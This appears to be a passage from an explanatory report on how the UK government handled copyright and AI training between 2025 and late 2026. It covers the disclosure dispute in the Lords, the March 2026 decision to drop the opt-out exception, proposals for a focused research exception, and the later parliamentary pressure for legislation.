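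Ministers objected to legislating piecemeal before they had finished analysing the consultation. That was a fair objection to the January amendments, which would have decided how to treat foreign models while the government was still consulting on the question. The objection was weaker against the May version, which left ministers to write the detailed rules. A duty to disclose would also have been useful under any of the consultation's four options.

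The unelected Lords normally give way to the Commons in the end, and in June they did.

### What peers got instead

The bill became law on 19 June 2025 without a duty of disclosure. Its sections 135 to 137 gave the government homework instead, which the UK Government summarised in its progress statement that December:

- **Section 135** required an economic impact assessment of all four options, covering copyright owners and AI developers of every size.
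- **Section 136** required a report with proposals on five subjects: technical tools, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. It also had to consider models developed abroad.
- **Section 137** required a statement of progress within six months.

Kidron's campaign shortened the deadline for the impact assessment and the report to nine months, from the twelve the government had originally offered. It also made ministers address enforcement and foreign models in public. But the Act required ministers only to make proposals, and they could comply by proposing to keep monitoring the subject.

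Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Peter Kyle as technology secretary, presented the progress statement on 15 December (UK Parliament, *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The statement described how officials had analysed the responses and whom they had met, but announced no policy. Kendall and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had held round tables with creative businesses, AI companies and academics, and had met MPs in October and peers in November.

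The government had also set up four technical working groups, with more than 50 members in total. The group on wider support for creatives met on 24 November, technical standards on 25 November, transparency on 2 December and licensing on 4 December. The statement lists only one meeting for each group, all less than a month before the statement was due. The groups could test ideas, but they had little time to settle disputes that had already prevented agreement on a voluntary code.

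### From a preferred option to none

Ministers moved away from the opt-out exception gradually. When they launched the consultation in December 2024, they described it as a way to help both creators and AI firms. Nandy said creators should be able to "know and control" how AI firms used their work, according to IBC. By May 2025, Kyle regretted having named a preferred option.

On 16 October 2025 a minister told MPs that the government had put "transparency and remuneration" at the heart of its principles, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. The consultation's three objectives had been control, access and transparency. Payment had clearly become more prominent and developers' access less so, although one shouldn't read too much into a short answer to a question about creators.

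When officials listed the four options in the December statement, they still labelled option 3 the government's preferred option. They also wrote that they were "continuing to consider all options", so the label seems to have described the original consultation rather than ministers' view by then. Asked about creators' control on 12 March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, said the government had consulted on a set of options and was still seeking views.

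Six days later, on 18 March, Kendall formally dropped the preference in a written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026). She said the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the plan and that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

Officials had also changed how they described what developers needed. In 2024 the aim was for developers to use large volumes of online content easily. In the March 2026 report, they wrote that any reform must let developers "access high quality content". A company can get high-quality content by paying for it, so the new aim is much easier to reconcile with licensing.

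### The decisions of 18 March 2026

In the report that accompanied Kendall's statement, the UK Government set out these decisions:

- **Opt-out exception (option 3):** it was "no longer the government's preferred way forward".
- **Broad exception (option 2):** the government would not take it forward "at this time".
- **Models trained abroad:** copyright law would stay as the High Court had interpreted it in Getty Images v Stability AI.
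- **Transparency:** officials would work with industry on best practice, which might inform later legislation.
- **Technical tools:** the government would encourage tools that the market developed and keep the need for regulation under review.
- **Licensing:** it would not intervene for now.
- **Enforcement:** it would neither create a regulator for AI and copyright nor give the job to an existing one.

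The government also proposed to remove copyright from works with no human author.

Officials said they dropped their preference for option 3 mainly because of strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. The evidence gaps already existed when ministers first backed the plan, so the opposition probably mattered more, especially since it came from several of the largest developers as well as from creators.

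About four in five respondents supported Option 1, which would have required licences in all cases, but ministers did not adopt that either. They thought the existing exceptions did not significantly hinder licensing, and that narrowing them could harm researchers and technology firms that relied on them for purposes unrelated to AI. They also still feared that applying UK copyright law to foreign models would lead to some being released in Britain late, with fewer features, or not at all.

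Getty's appeal gave ministers another reason to leave foreign models alone. The High Court judge who granted permission to appeal said the point of law had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The government preferred to let the courts decide and to seek closer agreement with other countries, partly through the World Intellectual Property Organization. Waiting for the courts made sense for the disputed meaning of "infringing copy", but it did not help with models that stay on servers abroad, which the import rules do not cover.

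The government declined to appoint a regulator, so Kidron's proposal to give the job to the ICO will not go ahead for now. Officials also considered Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Competition and Markets Authority, but found that neither had the right powers. They warned that creating a regulator, or giving an existing one new duties, would cost a significant amount, but gave no estimate. They also said that large AI companies already had to follow EU rules and that British rules would add complexity. A British regulator could have limited that complexity by accepting the paperwork companies prepare for the EU, but it would then have received the same vague summaries.

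In effect, the government had chosen option 0, at least temporarily. This kept the existing law, as most supporters of option 1 had wanted, but did not add the duty of disclosure they had also wanted.

Developers did not get what they wanted either. The government set aside option 2, which OpenAI and others had asked for, because of creators' concerns and uncertainty abroad. The Startup Coalition had warned during the consultation that companies would train on British works anyway, but that "the UK will not see the economic upside". That warning applies at least as well to the law as it stood after March. In 2026 the trade association CCIA was still campaigning for an exception.

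Kendall's statement offered AI companies other help, listing £500 million for a unit to build new British AI businesses and £1 billion for publicly owned supercomputers that researchers, including those in small firms, could use for free. If a shortage of computing power helps keep AI training out of Britain, the supercomputers may do more for some developers than option 3 would have.

### "No longer preferred" does not mean "ruled out"

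The government said it no longer preferred an opt-out exception, but it did not rule out introducing one. This was, if anything, a weaker rejection than the one it gave option 2. Kendall also said she had no preferred option, which left all four formally open. The law firm RPC summarised the position as no new broad exception "for now".

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had recommended that the government rule out a data mining exception for commercial AI and require commercial developers to obtain licences for the works they trained on, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. It also wanted a clear policy decision based on evidence. In their reply, ministers agreed with many of the committee's concerns but wanted to move more slowly.

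Kendall had cited the same committee in her March statement for its view that it would "take time to get this right". This was selective, because although the committee may well have accepted that transparency rules and licensing would take time to develop, it wanted ministers to reject the commercial exception straight away.

There is a good case for ruling out an exception, because the prospect of one discourages developers from buying licences now. Ruling it out would also have spared creators another campaign against a plan that almost nobody supported.

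The case for keeping the exception as an option is mainly that US courts may decide that training requires licences, which would make a British exception more attractive. But right holders would then have the most to lose from an exception, so keeping the option open is odd for a government that says it wants to protect them.

Even a firm promise might not have lasted. The new government proposed option 3 less than two years after the previous government retreated from its broad exception.

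The government said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the change would meet its objectives for the economy and for UK citizens. It did not say how it would judge this, and it had set no standard for its earlier promise to wait for good opt-out tools either.

### An exception for research or the public interest

The most popular alternative among respondents was a focused exception, which would permit data mining only for certain purposes. The government described two possible versions of this exception and promised to gather more evidence on alternatives.

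The first would cover science and research. For example, a small drug company that subscribes to several journals might want to train a model to look for promising molecules in 200,000 papers. Section 29A of the CDPA does not protect the company, because its research is commercial. A focused exception could let it copy the papers to build an analytical tool, but would not let a company copy songs to train a model that generates competing music.

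The second version would cover uses in the public interest, such as online safety and security. A program that detects harmful images has to analyse many pictures, and its makers could not practically ask every owner for permission. Some public bodies had also told the government they worried about infringing copyright when using AI to analyse material.

Several kinds of respondents supported some distinction between uses. One foundation model developer wanted easier conditions for models that do not generate content. Some broadcasters and distributors accepted more flexibility for AI that performs a particular task. An advocate for creators' rights said that if the government would not keep the existing law, it should at least consider a model's purpose and its effect on the market. Libraries wanted section 29A to cover research that universities and companies carry out together.

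The argument for the focused exception is that it would separate uses that compete with creators from uses that mostly do not. A paper on proteins, for example, loses no readers when a model finds a pattern in it. The benefits would also be more likely to stay in Britain, because officials expected the main users to be small firms and individual researchers in the UK. The exception would avoid much of the argument about opting out, at least for illustrators and musicians, because it would not let companies use their work to train models that generate competing pictures or songs.

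A research exception would do little for the government's original aim of bringing large-scale AI training to Britain. Officials expected developers to keep training general-purpose models in the United States. The exception would probably also not help the company in Leeds that wants to adapt a model to answer questions about old houses, because officials said it would not cover fine-tuning for purposes other than research. Small firms like this one had been among the most likely to benefit from option 3.

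Some publishers could lose money. Officials expected a focused exception to reduce licensing income less than the broader ones would, but commercial research organisations, which a research exception would help, may be among the main buyers of the data mining licences that academic publishers already sell. A publisher could still charge for access to its journals, and might be able to include mining in the price. Officials left open whether its contracts could also forbid mining, which section 29A, the existing exception for non-commercial research, does not allow.

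It would also be hard to limit a model to its original purpose. A company might copy the illustrator's fox, along with millions of other drawings, to build a research tool that traces how artistic styles spread, then adapt the tool into an image generator two years later. The law could forbid the company to reuse its copies, as section 29A already does. But if the High Court's reasoning in Getty is upheld on appeal, the trained model may contain no copies, so that rule would not stop the company from selling the image generator. Parliament would have to restrict the use of the model as well.

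The publisher RELX had raised a similar concern about the existing exception, section 29A. It wanted guidance that anyone who trains a model under that exception must obtain licences before commercialising the model. The same rule would close much of the gap in a public-interest exception, but it would not suit commercial researchers, who intend to sell something from the start. For them, the law would need to distinguish between selling a medicine that a model helped to find and selling the model itself.

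The government also proposed to limit any focused exception to lawful access, and to make clear that this excludes copies uploaded without permission. Creators would welcome that limit, but it is hard to reconcile with the example of online safety, because a program that looks for harmful material has to analyse whatever people upload, including much that they upload without the owner's permission. A public-interest exception might therefore need a different access rule from the one for research.

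None of these problems rules out a focused exception, and it has a better chance of agreement than option 3 had. But the support was for the general idea. Officials called their description of it "only illustrative" and said they would need clearer limits before they could assess its effects.

### After March 2026

The creative industries were mostly relieved that the government no longer backed the opt-out plan. Knowledgespeak's *UK Government AI and copyright consultation update* said the change reflected positions that Cambridge and other copyright holders had advocated. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* was less favourable, as its title suggests.

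Relief soon turned into pressure for legislation. At a meeting of freelance journalists in the House of Commons on 8 June, the Labour MP John McDonnell said that "we're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments" (The Freelance, *ʻNo means no’*, 2026). In July publishers urged ministers to make AI companies buy licences after Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in the United States (Koopman, *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*, 2026). The settlement shows how expensive an infringement claim can become, but it is weaker evidence that developers must pay to train, because the claim was over pirated books, not the training itself.

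Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they had used, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to respond. In its reply of 27 August, published with the petition, the government neither accepted nor rejected the duty. It said that a review of how creators can control their work online would help it decide whether to act, and that it would consider proposals such as Phelan's. This went slightly further than the March report, which mentioned possible future legislation but did not discuss a particular duty.

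The review was one of four pieces of work that Kendall had promised in March:

| Promised work | Timetable | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | Had not opened by the end of November |
| Taskforce on labelling AI content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | MPs were asking in October what progress ministers had made |
| Review of creators' control and transparency | No date given | Officials were still consulting experts and industry in late August |
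| Working group on independent and smaller creative organisations | No date given | Officials were still setting it up in late August |

Kendall also mentioned the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace where organisations could license digitised cultural material. A pilot had begun with a group of public institutions. The exchange might give developers a lawful source of museum and archive collections, but it is separate from any change to copyright law and would not help an illustrator find out whether a company had copied her work.

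A change of prime minister made it harder to tell who was in charge. Kendall's technology department and Nandy's culture department had led the work jointly. By August Andy Burnham was prime minister, and the reply to Phelan's petition came from a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan had meanwhile become the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, based in a third department, the Cabinet Office. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* noted that his appointment came with no mention of intellectual property.

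In *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026), the chair of the Lords committee made her case directly to the new prime minister. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but the letter was about AI regulation in general and did not mention copyright.

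On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked Ian Murray, the creative industries minister, which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would publish its review of creators' control, how it was supporting collective licensing, and how it was making sure its AI strategy took account of creators' interests. Three weeks earlier, she had told the authors' society ALCS that her committee's job was to hold the government's "feet to the fire" (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026).

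Ministers could reasonably say they were waiting for American court rulings before deciding on an exception, but that does not explain the delay to the consultation on digital replicas, which has little to do with whether AI training is fair use. Dinenage asked for answers by 30 October. Murray does not appear to have published a reply by early December, and ministers had announced no copyright bill by then.
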